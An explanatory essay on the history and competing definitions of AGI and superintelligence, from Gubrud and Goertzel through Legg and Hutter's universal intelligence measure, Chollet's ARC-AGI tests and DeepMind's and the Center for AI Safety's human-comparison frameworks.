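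The US government has used the term most loosely. In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The text of the order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), applies the new name to everything that an existing US law counts as artificial intelligence, as Giella reports. That law covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set, including spam filters and programs that play noughts and crosses. The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

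Others have resisted the change. Giella reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Congressman Ted Lieu said that Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". *Qui utilise la terminologie « superintelligence » ?*, a French survey of the industry's vocabulary, reports that Elon Musk and Zuckerberg have adopted the new name, but the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet still say "AI".

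Giella also reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Such a ban would cover most email software if it used the order's definition, but only machines that nobody has yet built if it used Bostrom's.

### When people say AGI and mean superintelligence

The meaning of "AGI" has been moving in the opposite direction. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that many people who now say "AGI" mean either ASI or something else, such as machine consciousness. He treats generality as separate from the level of intelligence, so in his view a machine can be general without being superhuman. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) also criticizes writers for often using "AGI", "superintelligence" and "ultraintelligence" interchangeably.

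The confusion is understandable because AI systems improve unevenly. Genewein and colleagues expect the first machine that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks to be superhuman at many of them already. They also suggest that a machine that only matched human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a kind of superintelligence, since no single person is an expert in everything. Yet METR defines AGI at roughly that level, as expert-level automation of the vast majority of non-physical work. The same machine could therefore be AGI to METR and an early superintelligence to Google DeepMind, even if they agreed about what it could do.

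## How "artificial general intelligence" got its name

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" appeared about thirty years after Good described his ultraintelligent machine. Before then, researchers used several other names for machines with broad abilities, none of which meant quite what AGI means now.

### Older names

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that machines would handle the whole range of human problems, and he returned to the subject with Allen Newell in a 1975 lecture. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1976) proposed that a "physical symbol system" has the means for "general intelligent action". Such a system is a machine that combines symbols into larger expressions and has processes for creating, changing, copying and destroying them, as an ordinary computer does. Newell and Simon thought that anything with general intelligence would turn out to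 be a physical symbol system, and that people could organise any large enough system of this kind to show general intelligence.

Newell and Simon used "general intelligent action" to mean intelligence with the same scope as a person's. In any real situation, the system can behave in a way that suits its goals and adapts to its surroundings, "within some limits of speed and complexity". This definition describes behaviour and does not mention symbols, so evidence could show that their theory was wrong, as they acknowledged. Its weak point is the clause about limits, because Newell and Simon did not say where the limits lie. If Ledger, the imaginary office system, plays five hundred hands of a new card game without improving, a critic can call this a failure to adapt, and a defender can reply that the game was too complex for it.

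In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) used "strong AI" to mean the claim that a computer with the right program "really is a mind" and literally understands things. He contrasted it with "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Searle rejected strong AI with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room and follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. His written answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program would not understand any either. Some critics replied that the man, the rules and the paper he writes on together understand Chinese, even if the man does not.

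The dispute over strong AI is about whether a machine understands, not what it can do. Searle assumed that the answers from the room were perfect, so a machine could do everything people expect of AGI without settling the dispute. His main example was a Yale program that answered questions about simple stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant had eaten his burnt hamburger. If the program really understood the story, strong AI would be true of it even though it was a narrow system.

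"Human-level AI" is closer to the usual meaning of AGI. *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013) points out that John McCarthy and others wrote about human-level AI long before the new name caught on. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), the book that spread the new name, objected that people are much better at some tasks than at others, so "human-level" is hard to define for a machine that does not resemble a person. For example, most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but do much better when the same problem is about a familiar social situation. A machine that did equally well on both versions could be above human level on one and below it on the other.

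### Gubrud's definition

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. The paper was mainly about assemblers, hypothetical molecular machines that could copy themselves and manufacture weapons in enormous numbers. Gubrud argued that evenly matched countries with such machines would feel pressure to start an arms race and then to strike first. He thought advanced AI could create the same danger even if assemblers proved impossible, because a general replacement for the human brain would remove a limit on the pace of weapons development. In the Cold War, that limit had been the supply of human effort, since people get tired, go home and resist "being herded into senseless wars".

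Gubrud set three conditions for "advanced artificial general intelligence". The systems must:

- "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed";
- be able to "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge";
- be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" for which people would otherwise have to supply the intelligence.

His examples included running a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or work like a brain.

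A machine could meet some of these conditions and not others. Complexity and speed are properties of the hardware, so a machine that planned battles well with much simpler hardware than a brain would not qualify. Usefulness in industry or war depends partly on how factories and armies operate. Gubrud probably expected the same machines to meet all three conditions, since he thought that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing human capability. A machine does not need rest, and people can copy it "without a 20-year educational process", an advantage that Good had overlooked in his reply to Bowden.

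The Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes Gubrud's definition without the words "industrial or military". The shortened version looks like a definition for work in general and hides how much Gubrud's concern with war shaped the original.

### From "Real AI" to AGI

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel did not know of Gubrud's paper when he and Cassio Pennachin were looking for a title for their book. Their working title was *Real AI*, but Goertzel later told Muehlhauser that this was "too edgy", because narrow AI is real AI too. Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked "pizazz" but liked the alternatives less.

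In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel (2011) explains why he and his colleagues did not use "strong AI", although the futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using it in roughly the sense they wanted. Searle had given the phrase another meaning, and its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insulting label for programs such as Deep Blue.

Goertzel was less certain in a later interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*. He thought either Legg or Peter Voss, another contributor to the book, had suggested the term, and that each might believe he had invented it. Legg has the better claim, because Goertzel named him alone in 2011 and 2013. Burnell and colleagues also credit Legg, but he co-wrote their paper.

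According to the same interview, Legg and Voss had in mind the "g factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Psychologists inferred g from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Machines need not follow this pattern, so the evidence for general intelligence in people does not carry over to them. Deep Blue's skill at chess, for example, was no guide to its ability at anything else.

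These accounts give slightly different dates. Burnell and colleagues date Legg's suggestion to 2001, while Goertzel dates the search for a title to "2002 or so". One chapter of the book has a postscript from July 2002, which fits either year. Goertzel says the book was published in 2005, but Springer, the publisher of Goertzel and Pennachin's book, dates the hardcover to 30 November 2006, the electronic edition to January 2007 and the copyright to 2007. Goertzel probably misremembered the year. In the same 2011 post, he also puts the second AGI conference in 2010, although the series began in 2008 and has met every year since.

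### What the book meant by AGI

In their preface, Goertzel and Pennachin describe AGI, "loosely speaking", as AI systems that have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", can solve a variety of complex problems in different contexts, and can learn to deal with "new problems that they didn't know about at the time of their creation".

The requirement to learn new problems excludes Deep Blue, and Ledger would have trouble meeting it too. But the definition includes no comparison with people, no reference to paid work and no required level of performance. A robot with the abilities of a good sheepdog could herd sheep, find its way home across strange country, work out how to open gates and learn new commands. If it also had some understanding of itself, it would arguably meet the definition, although nobody would call it human-level.

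The book's first chapter, also by the editors, gives a more demanding description of an AGI program as one that controls itself "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". A machine that could learn any job but never worried or felt anything would meet the preface's description but not this one. Requiring feelings also brings back the dispute about minds that Goertzel had wanted to avoid by not using the term "strong AI". The editors admitted in the preface that general intelligence was "not a fully well-defined term".

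### From a research programme to a threshold

A loose definition suited Goertzel and Pennachin because they were mainly naming a kind of research. They wrote that this "body of work" had never had a name and that they were calling it AGI, and they contrasted it with narrow AI and with purely theoretical work. In 2012, Wang and Goertzel still used AGI to mean research and development that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of another collection. In this sense, AGI is a field people can work in without ever building a generally intelligent machine.

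The researchers needed a respectable name. Goertzel told Musser that during the 1990s anyone who talked about building real thinking machines seemed like "a nutcase". He also told Muehlhauser that one of his main aims was to attract money and collaborators for his own projects. He and Bruce Klein, a futurist interested in extending human life, organised a free workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. The first full conference followed in Memphis in 2008. Goertzel kept the meetings open to every approach because he thought earlier discussions of human-level AI had tied the goal too closely to particular methods. A precise threshold would have caused more disagreement among the researchers, and none of them was close to reaching it.

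The term also referred to machines from the start. The preface calls a body of research AGI and, in the next paragraph, says that AGI means AI systems of a certain kind. It also reports that the most optimistic serious estimates the editors had heard put AGI five to ten years away, and the most pessimistic put it centuries away. Those forecasts must be about the machines, since the research was already under way. The meaning changed gradually, as people paid more attention to the machine that the researchers hoped to build and less to the research.

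AGI also became a company's goal. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg and others, gave a talk in San Francisco on ways to build AGI. He hesitated before saying the term, according to a profile on the website of SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers. The profile describes AGI as a hypothetical program that does intellectual tasks at least as well as a person, a comparison that Goertzel and Pennachin had tried to avoid. OpenAI later wrote AGI into its charter. By 2026 Legg, who had helped to name the research field, had co-written a paper with Burnell and colleagues that calls AGI a "critical milestone" and proposes a way to measure progress towards it.

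A research programme can have a vague name without much harm, because researchers with borderline projects can still attend its conference. A milestone, however, needs a definition precise enough to determine when someone has reached it. The phrase "a variety of complex problems" is too vague for that, because it doesn't specify which problems a machine must solve or how well.

### Did generality arrive with language models?

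Agüera y Arcas and Norvig (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, argued that the chatbots of the time had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They listed five ways in which the models were general:

- They covered any topic that people had written about online.
- They did many kinds of task, such as summarising, translating and explaining.
- They worked with images as well as text, and some also handled sound and video.
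- They used dozens of human languages, as well as computer code.
- They could take on a new task from instructions or a few examples.

The ability to follow new instructions is the most important of these for the argument. Engineers train a narrow system for tasks chosen in advance, but a user can describe a new task to a chatbot in a sentence. The essay's example is finding "equiantonyms", pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "open" and "shut". This comes close to Goertzel and Pennachin's definition, which includes the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was created. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig did not require self-understanding or feelings, and thought it wiser to keep intelligence separate from consciousness.

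They admitted that the models invented court cases and got simple sums wrong, but considered them already general despite these faults. They compared the models with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but could run many kinds of program. Musser makes the same point by contrasting pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general though "barely articulate".

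The comparison with ENIAC is only partly convincing. A slow computer with enough memory eventually gives the same answer as a fast one running the same program, so its speed doesn't affect which problems it can solve. But a weak language model may give a wrong answer no matter how long it runs.

Range and level of performance are separate dimensions, as a calculator and a mediocre chatbot show, but nobody can measure the range of tasks a system can do without first deciding how well it must do them. Some minimum is necessary, because a program that answers "seven" to every question attempts every task without being general. Suppose a model scores 90% on two of ten tasks, 60% on five and 30% on three. It can do all ten if the minimum score is 25%, seven if it is 50%, and two if it is 80%. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig chose a minimum when they wrote that the models performed "competently" at almost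 any information task that people can do in words and that testers can score.

Critics thought this minimum was too low. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, a reply written with the computer scientist Ernie Davis, Marcus (2023) pointed out that the models of that year could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess. According to Marcus, Legg also thought the essay had lowered the bar. The argument has continued with newer models. In a 2026 Nature commentary, reported in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, four researchers argued that current systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high benchmark scores are not the same as flexibility in the real world.

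Goertzel does not think AGI has arrived either, although he too separates generality from degree of intelligence and proposed a formal definition of generality in 2010. He told Musser that OpenAI's Astra model does nothing he could not do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first remark doesn't count against Astra's generality, because it would also be true of a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do, only faster. The missing spark is a more serious objection, but it counts against generality only if Astra cannot do original work at all. If Astra does such work badly, the shortfall is in its degree of intelligence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who also think AGI has not arrived, accept that language models have solved some open problems in mathematics, which suggests that a complete inability is unlikely.

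Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to the way the models learn. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet or use vast computing power for a simple question. It would be more compact than a person, have read far less, and learn and reason much better. People fail this standard by definition, so it is too strict for a machine meant only to match them. ARC Prize's definition is milder because it requires only that the machine learn as efficiently as a person does.

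## Definitions that do without a human yardstick

Goertzel and Pennachin described AGI without comparing machines with people, but they gave no way of measuring it. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name, worked on a measure with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), they aimed for a scale that would apply equally to people, dogs, flies and robots. An IQ score would not work because it ranks a person against a group, and the range of ability among machines keeps changing as technology improves. They condensed many expert definitions of intelligence into the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and wrote this as an equation.

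### A score over every environment

An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and changes the guess.

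The universal intelligence of an agent is its expected reward in every environment, weighted by the simplicity of the environment and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that selects the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
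- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some chosen computer, the reference machine.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, which lies between 0 and 1.

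Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so an environment that needs 20 bits counts for about a thousandth as much as one that needs 10. The weights cannot all be equal, because E is infinite and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58. If simple environments have most of the weight, agents that expect simple patterns will do well on average.

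The average matters because a good guess can turn out badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for answering yes, but is shot for the thirteenth yes. Answering yes is still the intelligent choice, and a dim player who says no in that round survives by luck. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The argument from Occam's razor certainly has a gap, because a rule for choosing between explanations doesn't by itself show that success in a simple world should count for more than success in a complicated one.

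Nobody can compute the sum. Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those never finish running, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify them all. Legg and Hutter had suggested testing the agent in randomly generated environments. Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a practical substitute for the sum in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

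They defended their definition, which nobody can apply exactly, by comparing it to the definition of randomness. No one can check a sequence for every possible pattern, but defining "random" as "passes these ten tests" would be worse, because someone could construct a regular sequence that passes all ten. They could also rank some agents without computing any scores. Deep Blue ranks very low because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue earns little reward in other environments. A crude program that records which actions have brought rewards in the past would score higher.

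### The choice of reference machine

The length of a description depends on the language. A programming language with a built-in command for shuffling cards describes card games briefly, while one with commands for drawing walls describes mazes briefly. Suppose there are only two environments, A with a description of one bit and B with a description of three. Their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. Agent X earns 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, and agent Y earns the reverse:

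- X scores 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.1 = 0.4625.
- Y scores 1/2 × 0.1 + 1/8 × 0.9 = 0.1625.

In another language, A might take three bits and B one. X then scores 0.1625 and Y scores 0.4625, although neither agent has changed. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change this way but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple.

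Hutter later helped to show how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close as one likes to the maximum. They also studied AIXI, Hutter's theoretical perfect agent, which weights all environments by simplicity and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI gets the top score if the test uses the same reference machine as AIXI does, but it can score close to the minimum if the machines differ. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

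One of their constructions uses an environment in which the first action leads either to full reward for ever or to none. If that environment has 99.9% of the total weight, every agent that makes the right first move scores above 0.999 and every other agent scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do. The language that gives it this weight would not have to look very strange. It could run every ordinary program with about ten extra bits, because ten bits reduce a weight to roughly a thousandth.

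The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language can change a description's length. Any universal computer can imitate any other with a translation program, so switching computers changes every description length by at most a fixed amount. If the translator is 100 bits long, the length of a million-bit description hardly changes. But a difference of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and short descriptions carry most of the weight in Legg and Hutter's sum. In the example with X and Y, a change of two bits reversed the ranking.

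The theorem does protect prediction. Someone who predicts a sequence one digit at a time sees the right answer after every guess, so the answers gradually correct a bad starting assumption, and changing the machine adds only a limited number of mistakes. But an agent that chooses actions sees only the results of the actions it takes. If it starts out convinced that leaving the house is fatal, it will stay indoors and never learn that it was wrong.

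Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and a sensible tester would not use them. But nobody has found a principled way to pick out the natural ones. In 2010 Markus Müller tried measuring how easily universal machines simulate one another, and found that this method gives no answer. People could agree on one reference machine, as they agreed on the length of the metre, but unlike a change of units, a change of machine can alter which of two agents counts as more intelligent.

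### Chollet's efficiency of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) rejected an absolute scale of intelligence and argued that even human intelligence is specialised. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a very simple rule. Every measure of intelligence therefore needs a scope, a chosen range of tasks. For AI, he thought the only scope researchers could meaningfully use was the tasks that matter to people, and he called a human frame of reference "necessary". People still choose what goes into his formula, although it contains no human score.

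Chollet's other complaint was about tests of skill. A developer can "buy" skill at a known task, either by building in knowledge or by supplying huge amounts of training data. A program could master a video game by storing the right move for a vast number of situations and looking up the nearest match. It would play well and be useless at the next game. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. For each task, his formula is roughly:

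value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The final score is the average of this result over the tasks in the scope. Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution that comes from neither the system's starting state nor the best solution to the training examples. Prior knowledge is the share the system has at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.2. The first needs experience of 0.4, and the second needs 1.0 because it has to see things several times. Leaving aside value and skill, which are equal, we divide difficulty by the sum of prior knowledge and experience. The first system gets 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1, and the second gets 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 0.5.

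Chollet measured all these quantities by the lengths of programs, so his formula also cannot be computed exactly and depends on a reference machine. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, calls both measures "highly subjective" for this reason. He adds that whether a program succeeds depends on its hardware and surroundings as well as its code. The choice of language can change each program's length by up to a fixed number of bits, which affects Chollet's ratios less when solutions are long than when they are short, as they are for short puzzles.

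People probably also mean more by intelligence than fast learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, calls the everyday notion too "sprawling" to reduce to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. Chollet would probably not object, because he wrote that he wanted a useful definition and did not expect wide agreement.

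### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet published a test with the definition. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. One task might require completing a symmetrical pattern, another finding the most common shape. The tasks require no language or schooling, only what some psychologists call core knowledge, which consists of basic ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and geometry. Every task is different, and Chollet kept 200 secret so that developers could not prepare for them.

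In this way he tried to hold prior knowledge and experience roughly constant, since he could not measure them. He acknowledged several weaknesses. Nobody had measured how much generalisation the tasks required, or shown that the scores predicted anything outside the test. To confirm that people could solve the tasks, he had tested only three, all with high IQs.

According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, most AI methods stayed below 20% on ARC-AGI-1 until 2024. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, reached about 20% by brute force, trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations, so some of the tasks evidently did not require what Chollet wanted to measure. The best contest entry passed 50% in 2024, and OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason through a problem before answering, also made progress.

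*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark, designed to have fewer tasks with near-trivial solutions, a wider useful range of scores, and proper data on how people perform. It kept the grids but made the rules more complex, often with several steps or with one rule depending on another. More than 400 untrained people tried the tasks, averaging about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 for the first version. The winning contest entry in 2025 scored 24%, but by December 2026 four teams had passed 85%, and Faisal reports a top score of 91.25%.

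There were two reasons for the third version, released in March 2026. One was that developers could again raise a model's skill at the puzzles through practice. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. The foundation suspects that this has happened, whether on purpose or not. ARC files store colours as digits, and Google's Gemini 3 wrote "Green (3)" in its reasoning although nobody had told it the code. This is good evidence that the model had seen plenty of ARC data, but it doesn't show how much of its score came from practice.

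The other motive was that a fixed puzzle can't test whether a system can work out what it needs to find out. Chollet already wanted an interactive format in 2019, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, calls the change the first major one since then. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, and the 110 secret games are deliberately unlike the 25 public ones.

The score for each level comes from dividing the number of moves in the human baseline by the number the machine makes, then squaring the result. A machine that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. At launch the best model scored 0.5%, and six months later GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness.

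This score is much narrower than Chollet's definition. His formula divides by prior knowledge and experience, while the test counts only moves. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, a machine can do any amount of computation between moves without losing points. A model that has trained on thousands of similar games gets the same score as one that has never seen a game if they make the same number of moves. The foundation relies on keeping its games secret and new to rule out such training.

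Researchers also disagree about which ability the games test. The designers intended to test reasoning, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that the results depend mainly on perception, meaning whether a model can see a picture in a grid of numbers. The foundation had concluded months earlier that perception was not limiting the models, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game without a harness and 97.1% with a specially designed one. That is fair evidence about that one game, but on another game the same model scored 0% with and without the harness, which could be a failure of perception or reasoning.

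*ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target" that requires new versions of the test. Chollet's definition has changed much less than the tests have, though the new versions may look like a change in the standard. If intelligence is skill at learning what one has not prepared for, a test stops measuring it once developers know the test well enough to prepare for it. The drawback is that critics can always respond to a high score by saying the machine must have prepared. To guard against this, the testers would have to say in advance what evidence of preparation they would accept and what score on new games would be conclusive.

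### Wang's limited resources

Well before the other two definitions, in 1995, the AI researcher Pei Wang, Goertzel's co-author in 2012, described intelligence as a system's ability to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources", in a passage that Legg and Hutter quote. A doctor in an emergency, for example, has to act before all the test results are in and without time to consider every possibility. For Wang, intelligence is the ability to cope with such shortages. His reasoning program, NARS, draws tentative conclusions from incomplete evidence and revises them as new information arrives.

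Legg and Hutter considered the mention of resources "superfluous, or wrong". If every real system has limited resources, there is no need to say so. If a new kind of computer removed the limits, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They added that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible by Legg and Hutter's formula, but it isn't intelligent at all by Wang's definition, because it needs unlimited computation. Legg and Hutter are closer to ordinary usage, since few people would deny that a machine was intelligent because it had plenty of memory. Wang's definition is more helpful to an engineer, who has to build something that can run. Unlike the other two definitions, it provides no scale, so it can't be used to tell which of two adaptable systems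 is more intelligent.

### Stability without a threshold

Legg and Hutter's definition is very stable once everyone has agreed on a reference machine. An agent's score would stay the same if half of all jobs disappeared or if people became better educated. New games make no difference either, because the set E already contains every game that a computer can run, including Good's randomized chess.

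Chollet's formula is less stable because it includes the value of each task, which he describes as subjective. If people change their minds about which tasks matter, an unchanged system's score can change. Fixing the tasks and their values at a stated date would prevent this, but somebody would have to choose them.

Ledger, the office system that cannot learn a new card game, would probably do poorly under all three definitions, although it could count as AGI under METR's definition. Aguilera Briones describes measures of learning, performance and mental profile as three different quantities, rather than three estimates of the same one. If so, better measurement will not make them converge.

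None of the three definitions specifies how intelligent a machine must be to count as AGI. Legg and Hutter did not know how well a person would score on their measure. They suspected that people might not do much better than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. A machine might therefore outscore every human by excelling at thousands of short, abstract games, even if it could not follow a conversation. Hardly anyone would call such a machine AGI.

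Those who use such measures to define AGI usually still base the threshold on human performance. ARC Prize compares machines with members of the public. Bennett, who builds on Wang's definition, sets a stricter standard by requiring an AGI to adapt at least as generally as a human scientist.

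## Definitions by comparison with people

A definition of AGI based on human performance has to specify which people and tasks to use and how to combine the results. Morris (2024) guessed in *Levels of AGI* that 100 AI experts would give 100 "related but different definitions" of the term. Since 2023, two groups at Google DeepMind and one led by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, have tried to make the comparison with people more exact.

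### A grid of levels

*Position*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), is the DeepMind paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI". Its authors, who included Shane Legg, reviewed nine earlier definitions and replaced the single threshold with a grid. The columns are "narrow" and "general", and the rows are levels of performance:

- Level 0, No AI: for example, a pocket calculator.
- Level 1, Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.
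- Level 2, Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 3, Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
- Level 4, Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile.
- Level 5, Superhuman: better than everyone.

"Levels of AGI", written in September 2023, rated Deep Blue as a Virtuoso narrow system and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a Superhuman one. It rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI because they were competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks. A general system at Level 5 would be a superintelligence. It would have to outperform everyone, but not by the wide margin that Bostrom required.

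The grid lets people with different definitions describe a machine in the same terms. Morris and colleagues matched Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition to Emerging AGI (Level 1), and OpenAI's to Virtuoso AGI. Two people who disagreed about whether ChatGPT was AGI could therefore agree that it was at Level 1.

"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill being tested, so the comparison group changes with the task. For English prose, it is adults who are literate and fluent in English. This makes Competent AGI much harder to reach than it sounds. The machine has to program as well as the median programmer, translate as well as the median translator, keep accounts as well as the median bookkeeper, and so on for most mental tasks, which no individual can do.

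A machine's percentile can also change while the machine stays the same. Suppose a machine translates better than 55 of 100 skilled translators, which makes it Competent at translation. If the 30 weakest give up translating and lose the skill, the machine beats only 25 of the remaining 70, or 36%, and is no longer Competent. Comparing machines with a sample of people from a stated year would prevent this.

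A system is placed at a level in the general column if it performs at that level on "most" tasks, but Morris and colleagues declined to say how many. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They called learning new skills a prerequisite for generality, but left open whether a system must always pass tests of it. It is therefore unclear whether Ledger, the imaginary office system that cannot learn a card game, would count as general.

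DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" paper leaves autonomy out of its grid and gives it a separate scale, because owners can choose how much freedom to give a machine. For example, even when fully self-driving cars are common, a learner will have to switch the system off to take a driving test. The scale has six levels, starting with a person doing everything. In the other five, the AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert that leads the work, and finally an agent that acts alone. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, requires AGI to be "highly autonomous". A machine that could do any job but was only allowed to answer questions could therefore be AGI on DeepMind's grid and fail OpenAI's definition. Autonomy still depends partly on ability, since a machine that needs correcting every ten minutes can't work alone even if its owner allows it to.

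### The well-educated adult

Morris and colleagues did not provide a test. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors came much closer to one in October 2025 with *A Definition of AGI*. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems against this definition from 0% to 100%, and only 100% counts as AGI.

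The authors took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many different mental tests and using statistics to find which scores rise and fall together. The authors adapted ten of its broad abilities and gave each a maximum of 10 points:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
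| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each ability has smaller parts. GPT-5 lost a reasoning point on adaptation, which means working out an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". It lost four points for retrieval because it often made things up. One sample question is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, and the correct answer is that he never fought there. Memory storage covers requests such as summarising the ending of a novel that the user shared the day before. In the speed tests, GPT-5 read, wrote and did sums quickly but scored nothing for reaction time or moving a mouse pointer.

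Grading is partly a matter of judgement. The definition specifies tasks, with examples, and lets graders choose the best tests available at the time. This keeps it from becoming outdated as a fixed set of questions would, but two careful graders could give the same model different scores.

In August 2026 the project's website, also called *A Definition of AGI*, still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, both now old models. The authors do not seem to have scored a newer one.

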